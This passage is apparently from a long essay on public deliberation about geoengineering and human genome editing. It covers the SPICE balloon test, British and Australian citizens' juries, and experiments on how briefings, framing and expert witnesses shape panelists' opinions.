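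The project team cancelled the test in the early summer of 2012, mainly because of a dispute over a patent application for the pipe technology. Matthew Watson, the lead scientist, gave the lack of international agreement as a second reason (Lemonick 2012, *Geoengineering Faces Dilemma*). The workshop participants had also wanted such an agreement, but nothing suggests that they influenced the cancellation. Patents had hardly come up in their discussions, although several participants distrusted commercial involvement.

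### Approving a test and approving deployment

Pidgeon and colleagues warn against reading acceptance of the test as support for stratospheric aerosols. Somebody who accepts only what people can control and reverse should accept the test but reject deploying the aerosols. Engineers can take the test balloon down in an afternoon, and if it fails, the damage is local. A layer of particles would affect every country, and stopping suddenly could be dangerous.

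It is harder to say whether a person who opposes deployment should allow the test at all. Suppose they put the harm of deployment at *D*, and the test changes the probability of deployment from *p*₀ to *p*₁. Even a perfectly safe test has an expected harm of (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*D*, which they have to compare with *V*, the value of what scientists would learn. If *D* is 1,000 and *V* is 3, they should refuse a test that raises the probability of deployment by half a percentage point, since its expected harm is 5, but allow one that raises it by a tenth of a point, since its expected harm is 1.

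The campaigners and the workshop participants could therefore have agreed that the balloon was safe and that aerosols were a bad idea, yet disagreed about the test because they disagreed about whether research tends to lead to deployment. A test may also make deployment less likely by showing that the idea does not work, in which case opponents of deployment should welcome the test.

Research into the effects of the particles, such as changes in rainfall, could persuade people either way, while research into delivery is mostly useful to those who have already decided to go ahead. The participant who complained about wasted money recognised this and wanted scientists to study the effects first. The complaint applied less to SPICE as a whole, which was also modelling the effects, but it was a good reason to doubt that the balloon was urgent.

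A staged review keeps *p*₁ close to *p*₀ only if someone is prepared to stop the project at a later stage. The participants who kept asking what would happen after the test were asking whether anyone would be prepared to do so.

### Could anyone govern it democratically?

Six months after the SPICE review, other British groups reached a much bleaker conclusion. In *Living the Global Social Experiment*, Macnaghten and Szerszynski describe seven groups of eight people, each of which met for three hours in Durham, Newcastle or London. The participants included engineers, gardeners, outdoor workers and mothers of young children. The moderators kept geoengineering experts out because earlier studies had found that lay people tend to adopt experts' definitions of an issue. The moderators first presented the case that reflecting sunlight could allow more time to cut emissions. They then presented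 campaigners' objections and the history of attempts to control the weather, including military ones, and asked what life and politics would be like in a geoengineered world.

Participants who were open to the idea attached conditions, which Macnaghten and Szerszynski group into five. People would need to be confident that:

- climate science was a reliable guide to policy;
- research could foresee the side effects;
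- research could establish that the method worked;
- governments would use it only to counteract climate change;
- existing political systems could cope with it.

As the groups examined these conditions, they came to think that nobody could meet them, and most early supporters grew sceptical. Some also began to doubt the value of research, since only full deployment would reveal the effects, making people "the lab rats", as one mother put it.

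The last condition worried several groups. Public-sector professionals asked how countries that could not agree on emissions would ever agree on this. When the moderators asked what kind of citizens the technology would need, one professional answered "gullible". Another group thought it could work only under a "benign dictatorship". Macnaghten and Szerszynski also consider the technology incompatible with liberal democracy, because no country or person can opt out once somebody deploys it.

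The main difficulty is that the people affected by a decision to change the climate would have no institution through which to reverse it. The lack of an opt-out can't be the whole problem, because citizens of a democracy can't opt out of its defence policy or its currency either, but they can vote out the government responsible. A farmer in Kenya would have no such power over a foreign government that was adjusting the world's temperature. Governments could in principle create an institution for reversing such decisions, but the participants had good reason to doubt that they would, given the record of climate negotiations.

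The method may have made the groups more sceptical. The moderators described military weather control before they asked whether governments would use the technology for its stated purpose. There was also no expert in the room to correct mistakes. One man feared that China might cool itself and make the north-east of England ten degrees colder. Winds in the stratosphere would spread the particles around much of the globe, so nobody could cool one region like this, but his question about who would be in charge is still a good one. Macnaghten and Szerszynski accept that some readers will think the materials shaped the responses, but argue that a realistic debate has to include these perspectives. They have a point, because the conventional account of geoengineering as a way to buy time also influences people. The SPICE workshops differed from these groups in their recruitment, experts and materials,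 so we cannot tell from a comparison which of these changed people's views of research.

### Scoring geoengineering against other options

Experiment Earth? left the details of cutting emissions out of the discussion, so participants mostly compared forms of geoengineering with one another. German environmental groups had complained about a similar limit in the assessment of herbicide-resistant crops, which started from the crops instead of the problem of weeds.

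Rob Bellamy, Jason Chilvers and Naomi Vaughan avoided this with a method called deliberative mapping. They asked a diverse group of citizens in Norfolk to judge geoengineering alongside ways of cutting emissions, and had specialists make the same comparison separately. The method builds on multi-criteria mapping, in which each person chooses criteria, gives every option an optimistic and a pessimistic score on each, and weights the criteria. An option's total is the weighted sum of its scores.

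In an invented example, someone gives speed a weight of 0.3 and safety a weight of 0.7. They score aerosols at 90 for speed but anywhere from 10 to 60 for safety, because so much could go wrong, so the weighted total ranges from 34 to 69. They score emission cuts at 30 for speed and 80 to 90 for safety, for a total of 65 to 72. The two options are close in the best case (69 and 72) but far apart in the worst (34 and 65). Giving each option a single average score would hide this difference.

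The citizens and the specialists in the Norfolk study largely agreed, and both rated geoengineering below cutting emissions. This is useful evidence because participants could apply their own criteria and the comparison included the obvious alternatives. But it does not answer the main argument for aerosols, which is that reflecting sunlight may be needed if emissions cuts come too late. Serious advocates do not usually claim that it is better than cutting emissions, and somebody can rank it last and still want it available.

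### British research in 2025 and 2026

Britain now has two public research programmes on geoengineering. NERC is spending £10.5 million on four projects that use only computer models and historical data. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of high-risk research, has a £56.8 million programme of 22 projects, a few of which include outdoor experiments.

Hopkins Van Mil's *Solar radiation modification* (2026) reports a dialogue that NERC commissioned with Sciencewise in 2025. Fifty-two people spent more than 17 hours on the subject that autumn and heard from 19 specialists. Noble's *Broad support for SRM research within bounds, report finds* (2026) notes that some of the specialists publicly opposed research on solar radiation modification. NERC's four projects were the main examples discussed, so participants could influence how scientists did the work but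 not whether NERC would fund it.

Participants welcomed computer modelling but disagreed about outdoor experiments. One thought that "the longer we spend on computer modelling, the worse the situation may become". Another could not see how a test in one country could ever be ethical when the technology would affect the whole world. Most were wary of deployment, but only a few ruled it out completely, and many wanted to keep it as a last resort.

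They also set conditions for deployment: a full understanding of all the risks, a global system of governance, cuts in emissions by any country that used the technology, and no harm to any country or region. Nobody could meet these conditions literally, because a changed climate will almost certainly leave some region worse off. The French government's demand in 1997 for proof of "the absence of risk" had the same defect. Many participants also thought global agreement was close to impossible. If they meant both this and their conditions, their conditional approval amounts to a refusal, which is the conclusion Macnaghten and Szerszynski's groups had reached.

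The phrase "last resort" is no clearer. A participant in Cornwall pointed out the difficulty in 2010: "Only in a climate emergency – well, what's a climate emergency?" Governments would also be under most pressure to use aerosols during a crisis, when they would have least time to negotiate or study the risks.

The dialogues of 2010, 2011 and 2025 all produced support for research and reluctance about deployment. The pattern lasted fifteen years, but all three dialogues took place in Britain with NERC's support, and scientists answered participants' questions in each. One participant in 2025 said that "hearing from someone doing the science" had "turned my whole mind in favour of it". People who have not spent hours with scientists may be less willing to support research. *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States*, which combines interviews, focus groups and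 a survey of 3,076 people, found more opposition than support in Americans' first impressions.

Hopkins Van Mil concedes that the dialogue did not explore outdoor experiments in depth and recommends another dialogue on them. ARIA meanwhile relies on consulting people near each site. According to ARIA's *Oversight and governance*, the effects of an experiment must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. Research teams must publish an independent assessment of the experiment's environmental impact, meet local people and let them help design the experiment. An independent committee then judges whether the consultation was good enough, as ARIA's *Community engagement* explains.

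In April 2026 the programme's director, Symes (2026), reported in *Exploring Climate Cooling* that one team was pumping seawater onto Arctic ice in Canada to thicken it. ARIA was also supporting work on brightening clouds over the Great Barrier Reef, with more outdoor experiments to follow. Three other teams were still looking for sites, and no site in Britain had been confirmed.

Neighbours are the right people to ask about noise, safety and access to a beach, but they have no special claim to decide whether the world should have the technology. ARIA's rules deal thoroughly with direct harm from an experiment, but such harm was never the main objection to SPICE.

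### Countries more exposed to climate harm

People who face the worst droughts, storms and floods have the most to gain from geoengineering, and may also have the most to lose if it goes wrong. A survey by Chad Baum and colleagues, published in 2024, covered more than 30,000 people in 30 countries. Respondents in poorer regions were more favourable to geoengineering than those in richer ones, partly because they were younger, felt more urgency about the climate and felt more vulnerable to it. They were also more worried that the technology would weaken efforts to cut emissions, and that the risks of reflecting sunlight would fall unequally on rich and poor countries.

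Views therefore seem to differ with exposure to climate harm, though more exposed people are not simply more supportive. The evidence is limited because poverty is not the same as exposure, and survey respondents have had little chance to form a considered judgment. A separate study of 22 countries, summarised by Hopkins Van Mil, found that people expected reflecting sunlight to be only slightly effective and accepted it reluctantly, with conditions.

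Experiment Earth? tried to test the effect of exposure to climate risk within Britain by holding a separate discussion with ten residents of a part of Cardiff at risk of flooding. Ipsos found their views very similar to those of the other participants. A three-hour session with ten people could only have revealed a large difference, and flood risk in Cardiff is a poor substitute for repeated crop failures.

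One of ARIA's projects comes closer to asking people with relevant experience. Its researchers are running focus groups with people who live below active volcanoes in the Philippines, to learn how changes in the weather after eruptions affect them. No briefing can replace that experience, but it is experience of sudden, local disruption. A permanent layer of particles would be thinner, worldwide and deliberate. Even people who lived through the cooling after Pinatubo had no reason to blame a government for it.

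## Human genome editing: panels with and without personal experience

People with relevant experience are much easier to find for human genome editing than for geoengineering. Genome editing means making targeted changes to DNA. If doctors edit cells in a living patient, usually only that patient is affected. If they edit an embryo, the person it becomes can pass the change to their descendants, so this is called heritable editing. Britain, like most countries, forbids starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. But many people live with the hereditary diseases that editing might prevent, and organisers can put them on a panel.

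A 2021 Australian citizens' jury drew its members from the general population. Everyone on a 2022 British jury had a genetic condition or was closely related to someone who did.

### The Australian jury, 2021

The universities of Tasmania and Canberra organised the Australian jury with money from a federal fund for medical research. Nicol, Paxton, Niemeyer and colleagues (2022) describe in *Genome Editing* how they first studied 31 people to map the range of opinion. They then screened 123 candidates and chose 23 with differing opinions and backgrounds. This was sensible, since a random panel of 23 has about a 9 per cent chance of including nobody who holds a view shared by a tenth of the population. Another 21 people formed a control group, which the American forum of 2008 had lacked.

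The jurors met for four days in Canberra to consider when, if ever, and on what conditions editing human genomes might be acceptable. They heard from seven experts, including Jackie Leach Scully, a bioethicist who directs a disability institute. According to UNSW's *The Australian Citizens' Jury on Genome Editing* (2021), she asked whether the promise of "correcting" genes might make people less willing to support disabled people and their families.

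The jury's 12 recommendations express majority views. Most jurors supported editing a patient's own cells to relieve suffering, if the patient could give meaningful consent. They were more cautious about heritable editing, which they thought should be considered only after more research and public discussion, and then only to help people have healthy children who are genetically their own. The majority opposed using heritable editing for enhancement and wanted fair access to treatment.

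Some jurors had reservations about every kind of editing, while others feared that too much regulation would hold up progress. They disagreed most about creating human embryos for research, which a few found unacceptable in any circumstances. The jury did not have time to discuss this properly, so the organisers returned to it in interviews and an online forum.

The jurors became more favourable to genome editing as they deliberated. However, they told the organisers that they needed more time and more critical witnesses, according to the project's interim report, quoted in the law blog post *Genome Editing* (2021). Their change of mind is therefore weak evidence of what they would have concluded after hearing a stronger case against it.

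### The British jury, 2022

The British jury met for four days in September 2022 at the Wellcome Genome Campus near Cambridge. Its sponsor, Wellcome Connecting Science, belongs to the same legal entity as the Sanger Institute, a large genome research centre. The sponsor's *Report of the UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2022) describes the jury in detail.

Genetic Alliance UK, which represents patient groups, advertised for jurors through its networks. From 95 eligible applicants, the organisers used random numbers to choose 24 who would resemble users of National Health Service genetics clinics, most of whom are women. They deliberately included many who had considered pre-implantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), in which doctors test embryos made by in vitro fertilisation and implant an unaffected one. Three fell ill and withdrew. Of the 21 who took part, seven had a genetic condition,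 nine were parents of someone with one, and five were other close relatives.

The jury had to decide whether there were "any circumstances" in which a British government should consider legalising the editing of embryos to prevent serious genetic conditions. The organisers asked jurors to assume that editing would one day be completely accurate, so that they could concentrate on the ethical and social questions.

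Twelve speakers gave evidence, including a bioethicist who argued for acting now, a Christian and a Muslim ethicist, and a former government adviser. Scully argued for waiting. Esther Fox, who gave a patient's perspective, argued that editing threatens disabled people's identity. Scully and Fox appeared only on video, so jurors could not question them directly, while the bioethicist who argued for acting now went from table to table answering questions.

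At the end of the second day, 16 jurors voted yes, two voted no and three didn't know. The organisers then replaced the yes-or-no vote with a scale from 0 to 10.

| Position on the scale | Third day | Fourth day |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10: at or near "actively debating changing the law now" | 5 | 13 |
| 7–8: at or near "consider it, with strong guarantees and conditions" | 11 | 4 |
| 6: uncertain, leaning towards yes | 3 | 2 |
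| 4–5: undecided or leaning towards no | 0 | 0 |
| 2–3: at or near "perhaps in future, but not now" | 2 | 2 |
| 0–1: at or near "never" | 0 | 0 |

Wellcome Connecting Science reported the final vote as 17 to 4, counting the two jurors who leaned towards yes as opponents. But even the two jurors who gave the lowest scores chose a position that allowed for acceptable circumstances in the future, so the result, taken literally, was 21 to 0. Curato, Parry and van Dijk (2023) also write in *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report* that all the jurors thought the government should consider debating a change.

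Some jurors had complained after the first vote that the word "any" made the question leading. They were right, because anyone who can imagine one acceptable case has to answer yes. Wellcome Connecting Science nevertheless announced that the jury "votes in favour of editing human embryos", a headline that GMWatch criticised. Most jurors later expressed broad support for using the technology, but the vote was about whether the government should consider changing the law.

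The shift between the third and fourth days is more informative. Jurors heard no new witnesses in that time, only a short talk by the project leader on definitions of "serious". They spent most of the time writing the conditions they wanted, which may have made many of them feel safer supporting a change. Seeing that most of the others were in favour may also have influenced them.

They agreed on 15 conditions, among them:

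- a clear framework for deciding which genetic conditions qualify, to prevent misuse for enhancement (20 of 21 jurors);
- a law against discrimination on the grounds that someone has, or has not, undergone editing (20);
- a real choice to refuse without any disadvantage (19);
- free and equal access through the National Health Service (17);
- editing only for people who have no alternative, for example because PGD has failed (15).

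The jurors who gave low scores thought that society still treated disabled people too unequally and that editing might make this worse. Jurors also disagreed, more quietly, about race. Curato and colleagues saw jurors from ethnic minorities raise unequal access to health care, but the subject got little discussion at the tables. The three people who had withdrawn were all Black British and had sickle cell disease or beta thalassaemia, both inherited blood disorders.

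### Why the two juries are hard to compare

Both juries gave conditional approval, opposed enhancement and asked for equal access. They differed mainly in urgency. Most of the British jurors wanted the government to start discussing a change in the law, while the Australian majority put off heritable editing. The juries' questions and samples differed too much to tell whether personal experience explains this difference.

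The assumption of perfect accuracy could have produced the difference by itself. The Australians wanted more research partly to make sure heritable editing was safe, which the British jurors had been told to assume. The Australians also judged heritable editing alongside the less controversial option of treating patients' own cells. The British jurors discussed that option too, but they were asked only about embryos.

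Panels this small would have been hard to compare even if they had been asked an identical question. If 80 per cent of affected people and 50 per cent of everyone else supported a change, comparing one panel of each kind would show a statistically significant difference only about half the time. Organisers would need several panels of each kind, all given the same briefing and witnesses.

### Three kinds of experience

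People who live with a condition know what it is like, but their opinion of it may change. One British juror, diagnosed at 16, said they would have wanted someone to take the condition away at that age. Now nearly 50 and happy, they said "there's no way I'd remove it", then added that they might feel differently a week before their next operation. An observer cannot simply pick one of these answers as the true one. The older juror knows far more about living with the condition but, unlike an embryo, has also built a life and an identity around it.

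People with similar experience of disease can evidently disagree as much as people without any. Parents on the jury had seen what a disease does to a child, and some had lost a child. According to Wellcome Connecting Science, the difference in opinion between these parents and jurors who had a condition themselves became especially clear when the jury tried to define "serious". A juror whose own condition met the definition asked, "Does that seriousness reduce the value of my life?" Another, who was living with "excruciating physical and emotional pain", asked how much more suffering people needed to see before the law changed.

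A panel needs to include parents, because 72 per cent of genetic conditions begin in childhood and many leave people unable to speak for themselves. But some of the most severely affected people will always be missing. They may have died young, be too ill to travel or have an intellectual disability that the format does not accommodate. Some jurors noticed this and felt obliged to speak for those who were absent.

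Nobody has the third kind of experience, which is living in a society where editing is common. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third child was born later. Those children may one day describe what it is like to have an edited genome, but they are growing up in a world where hardly anyone else has one. The Danish gene therapy panel of 1995 had a similar lack of experience to draw on when it considered how treatment might change people's view of themselves.

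The British jurors wondered whether support and research would decline as a disease became rarer, and whether people would blame parents who refused editing. One wrote that once the extreme conditions had gone, "the less extreme becomes extreme; where do we stop?" They also had a precedent in preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), which nine of them had used or considered. A majority accepted a statement that the use of PGD had already expanded beyond its original limits, though three voted against including it.

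Jurors with a condition have an advantage here too. They know how society treats people with disabilities now, which is useful evidence about how a society with edited people might treat those without the edit. Experience of employers similarly helped participants in the synthetic biology dialogue judge whether scientists would report their mistakes.

### Knowledge and interest

Affected people may be better informed, or they may just want a particular result. The British organisers considered both possibilities. They wanted to know whether patients were pushing for a change in the law, since patients would probably be the first to be offered embryo editing. Jurors often said they had "skin in the game". Sophie Peet of Genetic Alliance UK hoped the jury would give patients a "loud and firm voice". Patients are entitled to campaign, but a panel convened partly to strengthen their voice is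 a poor guide to what disinterested people would conclude.

However, the jurors' interest was less direct than it might seem, because editing embryos cannot cure anyone already born. One juror realised during the week that a new law would probably come too late for their family. Embryo editing might benefit people hoping to have a healthy child, but it might harm people with a condition if public support for them shrank. The published votes are not broken down by group, so readers cannot tell whether these interests affected the result. The applicants had also responded to an advertisement about editing embryos, so they may have had stronger opinions than other patients.

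Organisers have tried several ways of handling personal interests. Recruiters for the closed groups in the British debate on genetically modified crops turned away people with a stake, which also excluded much of what those people knew. A more common solution is to let affected people testify and leave the verdict to others. *Moving beyond the Court of Public Opinion* describes a Canadian jury on paying for drugs for very rare diseases, in which members of the public heard evidence about how such diseases affect patients and carers. This separates knowledge from interest quite well, but somebody has to choose which patients' experiences the jury hears about, and a witness like Fox would leave a very different impression from a parent who has lost a child.

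Organisers can also ask jurors to put their own interests aside. *Involving a Citizens' Jury in Decisions on Individual Screening for Prostate Cancer* reports that all the men on one jury favoured a blood test for prostate cancer beforehand, but only 12 per cent did afterwards. The organisers had told the men to think of the common interest, and concluded that they had done so. But self-interest could explain the change more simply, if the men learned that the test might do them more harm than good.

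The British organisers assured jurors that they represented only themselves and their own experience, but some jurors still felt they had to be "objective". To protect privacy, the organisers did not tell jurors who had which condition, and some jurors suspected that healthy carriers of a faulty gene outnumbered people who were ill. Afterwards, members of the organising team disagreed about whether a jury was the right format for people with so much at stake.

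Affected people have a good claim to be heard as experts on living with their conditions, just as the Cumbrian farmers were experts on their hills. That does not give them sole authority over a change that would affect other people's descendants and the treatment of everyone with a disability. The reasons a patient panel gives and the conditions it sets are therefore more useful than its vote. For example, few panels of healthy people would have thought to ask how many generations a law against discrimination should protect.

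### The plan for a global assembly

Both juries were meant to contribute to a citizens' assembly with members from around the world. *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing* (Dryzek and colleagues, 2020), published in *Science*, proposed the assembly on the grounds that a practice banned in one country may move to another. *How far with genome editing*, in *Cosmos*, traces the idea to a 2011 article that Dryzek co-wrote. Genome editing became the assembly's topic after Sonya Pemberton, a documentary-maker, approached the Australian researchers.

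Dianne Nicol, one of the assembly's proposers, said it should be about "better understanding community concerns and expectations", according to Science in Public's *Why plumbers and teachers should have a say on designer babies*. It was not supposed to decide whether the world should ban heritable editing. The aim was modest for a global body but realistic, since no world government exists to carry out the assembly's decisions.

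There is no public sign that the assembly had met by December 2026. Participedia's *Global Citizens' Assembly on Genome Editing* lists it as ongoing and names the Australian and British juries as its components. Curato, one of its lead investigators and an evaluator of the British jury, was already calling it a "potential" assembly in 2023. The format is feasible, as a separate Global Citizens' Assembly on climate and food has shown. That assembly began choosing recruitment locations in September 2025 and had produced 22 calls to action by June 2026, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*.

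Another group, the Global Observatory for Genome Editing, held an international summit in 2025. In *A Reset for Bioethics*, Hunt, Kysar and colleagues call for deliberation that no longer starts from the science and technology and that covers a wider range of questions. In slides for the Australian jury, titled *Human genome editing and disability*, Scully had likewise suggested asking "What kind of society do we want?" before asking whether to edit. Neither national jury had a question that broad.

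In *Toward a Global Deliberative System for Genome Editing*, Dryzek (2025) draws on recent juries and assemblies to argue that random selection does not necessarily produce representative or transformative conversations. He suggests recruiting "invested participants" and deliberately including more people with marginal views. An assembly chosen this way would probably hear more of the arguments, but its votes would be a poor measure of how many people worldwide agree with them.

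## Experiments on briefings, expert witnesses and framing

The two genome editing juries differed in too many ways to show how much their briefings mattered. Researchers can isolate the effect of a briefing by giving similar groups the same question and changing only what they read or whom they hear. Most such experiments on unfamiliar technologies have been short surveys, which cost far less than panels. These surveys can show that a feature of a briefing changes people's opinions, but not whether the change would last through four days of questions and discussion.

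### Two balanced paragraphs

In December 2006 Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and his colleagues surveyed 1,862 American adults online. About 1,500 read only a short definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on its potential benefits and one on its potential risks. Everyone then rated the benefits against the risks on a four-point scale, with higher scores more favourable. The average ratings were almost identical, 2.66 without the two paragraphs and 2.65 with them (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2008, *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*).

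However, people with different values reacted in opposite ways. Among "hierarchical individualists", who like clear lines of authority and put the individual before the collective, those who had read the paragraphs averaged 0.16 points higher than those who had not. Among "egalitarian communitarians", who have the opposite values, those who had read them averaged 0.16 points lower. The two groups did not differ significantly without the paragraphs. The published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), presents this as strong evidence of cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risks that fit one's values.

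Each shift was only about a twentieth of the scale's range. The experiment also compared different people, so it did not measure whether any individual changed their mind. But the result counts against the hope that accurate information alone will bring the public to agree.

It is less clear that the readers were biased. The benefits paragraph mentioned sporting goods and skincare products, while the risks paragraph mentioned environmental harm and threats to privacy. Two people who believed every word could still disagree about whether the benefits outweighed the risks, because they cared about different things. People who read only the definition had little to apply their values to. On this interpretation, the briefing helped readers work out what they thought.

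The survey also casts doubt on a common argument for educating the public, that learning about nanotechnology makes people favour it. Of those who already knew something about nanotechnology, 81 per cent expected net benefits, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. But the informed group was also less worried about mad cow disease, private gun ownership and gay marriage, which their knowledge of nanotechnology cannot explain. More likely, people who worry less about such things were more willing to read about a new technology.

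### Facts, headlines and analogies

A later experiment by the same group kept the facts constant and varied the framing. About 1,600 Americans each read one of four invented newspaper articles. All four contained the same box of balanced information, but the headline and the first and last paragraphs emphasised different uses of nanotechnology. The table gives average scores from Kahan and Rejeski (2009), *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, on a six-point scale where a higher score means more concern about the risks.

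| Use emphasised | All readers | White men who were hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods | 3.06 | 2.74 | 3.03 |
| Government monitoring of pollution | 3.13 | 3.18 | 3.01 |
| Profitable products that clean the environment | 3.17 | 2.89 | 3.14 |
| Defence against chemical and biological weapons | 3.26 | 2.99 | 3.36 |

The researchers predicted that the article on consumer goods would reassure the individualist men and worry the egalitarians, and the article on pollution would do the reverse. The men reacted as predicted, but the egalitarians' scores barely differed. The researchers also expected the article on cleaning the environment to please both groups, but it did not reassure the egalitarians. The article on weapons caused the most concern overall, perhaps because readers' fear of the weapons carried over to the technology meant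 to detect them.

Among the individualist men, 49 per cent of those who read about consumer goods agreed that the risks of nanotechnology were likely to be large, compared with 62 per cent of those who read about pollution monitoring. This difference is harder to defend than the division in the first experiment, because the size of a risk is closer to a question of fact. But fewer than 80 individualist men read each version, and a difference this big would arise by chance about one time in ten.

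Kahan and Rejeski call the effect of emphasising one use of a technology large and "largely unpredictable". Their figures are better evidence that the effect is unpredictable than that it is large. An organiser who suspects a briefing is slanted therefore cannot safely correct it by guessing which way it will shift people's views.

In 2011 James Druckman and Toby Bolsen published experiments on carbon nanotubes and genetically modified food that compared arguments with and without facts. Adding facts to an argument did little to make it more persuasive. People who had already formed a clear opinion tended to interpret new facts in its favour. If panelists do the same, the material they read first will affect how they interpret everything that follows, including the cross-examination.

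In an online experiment with members of the British public, *Like artificial trees?* (Corner and Pidgeon, 2014) found that people were more likely to support geoengineering if they had read a description comparing it to natural processes. Adam Corner pointed out in Carbon Brief's *It's a bit like a tree* that scientists often use such comparisons to explain unfamiliar ideas. For instance, they call a machine that captures carbon dioxide an artificial tree.

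The organisers of the SPICE workshops had avoided comparisons with nature for this reason, but these comparisons can be informative. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo is evidence that such particles cool the planet, though people who hear about it may wrongly conclude that a programme of injections would be over as quickly. A good briefing would make the comparison and explain where it fails.

The list of options is also part of the framing. Rob Bellamy and colleagues included emissions cuts alongside geoengineering in their Norfolk study. No matched group judged geoengineering on its own, so the study cannot show how much adding emissions cuts affected people's opinions.

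### Who presents the case

*Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008) tested the effect of the messenger on about 1,600 Americans. Some read two unsigned arguments, one for suspending nanotechnology development until scientists knew more about the risks and one for continuing it in the meantime. About 800 others read the same arguments next to photographs of fictional university experts. Invented book titles, such as *The War on American Manhood* and *People Before Profit!*, made the experts' values obvious.

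When an egalitarian expert argued for suspension and a hierarchical one for continuing, the gap between egalitarian and hierarchical readers grew. When the experts swapped positions, egalitarian readers became the more favourable group. The gap almost vanished when experts of both kinds were equally likely to appear on either side. Readers still disagreed, but their values no longer predicted which side they took. These effects were modest. Across all conditions, the average scores of these two groups, and of individualists and communitarians, stayed between 3.28 and 3.76 on a six-point scale.

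Real panels often hear an environmental campaigner on one side and a company scientist on the other. This resembles the line-up that widened the gap, so it may encourage panelists to follow the witness they identify with. Panelists can reasonably trust a witness who shares their values to weigh harms and benefits as they would, but shared values don't make the witness a better judge of whether a particle is toxic. Panelists do have an advantage over the survey's readers, because they can question the witnesses and notice who avoids answering.

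Evidence from real panels on this point is mostly descriptive. Three citizens' juries on onshore wind farms, with 47 jurors in all, met in different parts of Scotland in 2013 and 2014. A board that included people with opposing views on wind power oversaw the project. Researchers have used these juries to study how organisers choose witnesses and how jurors respond to them. However, the organisers did not vary the witnesses experimentally, so researchers cannot tell from these juries what jurors would have concluded after hearing different witnesses.

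### Learning and discussion

Panelists may change their views mostly before they start to deliberate with one another. In a 2003 study, Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer examined a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland, Australia, in which twelve jurors spent four days on the future of the Bloomfield Track, a disputed road through the Daintree rainforest. The researchers measured the jurors' attitudes at the start, after they had visited the area and heard witnesses, and again after the formal discussion. Most of the change had occurred by the second measurement.

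The result is suggestive, but the information and discussion stages overlapped. Jurors who spend days together talk over lunch, and questioning a witness in front of others is a kind of discussion. The information stage also came first, when opinions could change the most. One jury of twelve people is too small to settle the question, and the British genome editing jury is a counterexample, since many of its members changed their scores after hearing the last witness.

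Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, analysed two online deliberative polls run with the technology company Meta. In the first, in 2022, 6,342 people in 32 countries read balanced material, discussed it in small groups and questioned experts. A control group of 6,101 did none of this but answered the poll's questionnaire twice. The second poll, in 2023, had 1,529 participants and 1,094 controls.

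The researchers looked at whether people changed places when ranked by how much they were in favour, as well as whether opinions converged. They measured changes in the ranking with Kendall's τ, comparing who was more in favour in every pair of people before and after. τ is the share of pairs whose order stayed the same minus the share whose order reversed. A τ of 1 means that nobody changed places, even if everyone became more favourable.

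In 2022 the median τ across the 71 questions was 0.25 for participants and 0.30 for controls. This means that about 62 per cent of pairs kept their order after deliberating, compared with 65 per cent of pairs in the control group, who only answered the questions twice. The difference was small but appeared on 69 of the 71 questions, and the 2023 poll had a similar result. Most of the reshuffling happened without deliberation, so organisers who survey a panel before and after, with no control group, are likely to credit the panel with changes that would have happened anyway.

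Goyal and colleagues used a third event to study which features of the discussions were associated with changes of opinion. In it, 617 people connected with American colleges discussed political reform, climate and the economy in 116 groups. A language model rated 6,232 statements for support, novelty and justification. When a group's statements were one point more supportive on a scale from 0 to 2, its average opinion shifted about 1.6 points further towards support on a scale from 0 to 10. This link was stronger in groups whose statements scored higher for justification. Novelty made no detectable difference.

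Goyal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people take up well-reasoned arguments. But the model gave high justification scores to statements that included "examples or anecdotes", and a vivid anecdote can support a bad argument. The direction of cause is also uncertain, as the researchers acknowledge. Participants may have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken in favour of their new opinion.

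The control groups cannot be used to separate the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion, because they received neither. A better design would have four groups: one that only reads, one that only discusses, one that does both and one that does neither. It would also answer Cobb's question about whether the 2008 American forum needed its meetings.

### Why balance has no neutral definition

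Organisers routinely promise balanced briefings, but they can define balance in several incompatible ways. They can, for example, give each side equal time, or give each view time in proportion to the number of experts who hold it. Equal time can make a fringe opinion look respectable. Proportional time avoids this, but someone must first decide who counts as an expert.

Suppose an hour's hearing is divided in proportion to expert opinion, and the experts on a new crop are 80 genetic engineers and 20 ecologists. Five per cent of the engineers and 60 per cent of the ecologists think the crop is too dangerous to release. Opponents make up 16 per cent of the whole group, so they get about ten minutes. If only ecologists count, because the question is about the effects of releasing a plant, opponents get 36 minutes. The Norwegian food panel of 1996 favoured ecologists in much this way, but a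 genetic engineer could have objected, and no rule of proportion can settle which field is relevant.

A panel also can't decide how much attention a minority warning deserves just by counting experts fairly. If the majority is wrong, the harm may be permanent, so a panel might want to hear more from the minority than its share of the experts would justify. How much more is a value judgement, like the burden of proof in the German assessment.

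Even a plain description can favour one side. Castle (2006), in *The Balance Between Expertise and Authority in Citizen Engagement About New Biotechnology*, describes a study in which 1,365 Canadians rated genetically modified pigs and salmon as they learned more about them. The researchers meant to describe the technology first and give its risks and benefits later, but they could not explain the pigs without mentioning that they needed no feed supplement and so did less harm to the environment. Ratings of the pigs rose at once. Ratings of the salmon, described as growing faster, fell at first and recovered when people associated fast growth with lower prices. No comparison group received the information in another order.

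Castle worries that people may treat the academics who brief them as authorities and give their information more weight than it deserves. He did not test this, but his study illustrates the problem. Experts involved in developing the animals advised on the risks and benefits, and consumer researchers advised on how palatable the text would be, so participants who took the text for a neutral academic account would have been too trusting.

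### Which safeguards work

Of the four usual safeguards for a briefing, only opposed witnesses appear to have had anything like a controlled test, in the survey by Braman and colleagues. On that evidence, organisers should look for witnesses whose positions are unexpected given their values, such as an environmentalist who favours the technology or a business-minded sceptic. Such witnesses may be hard to find. Using them also only stops opinions from dividing along the lines of people's values, and the panel can still be wrong.

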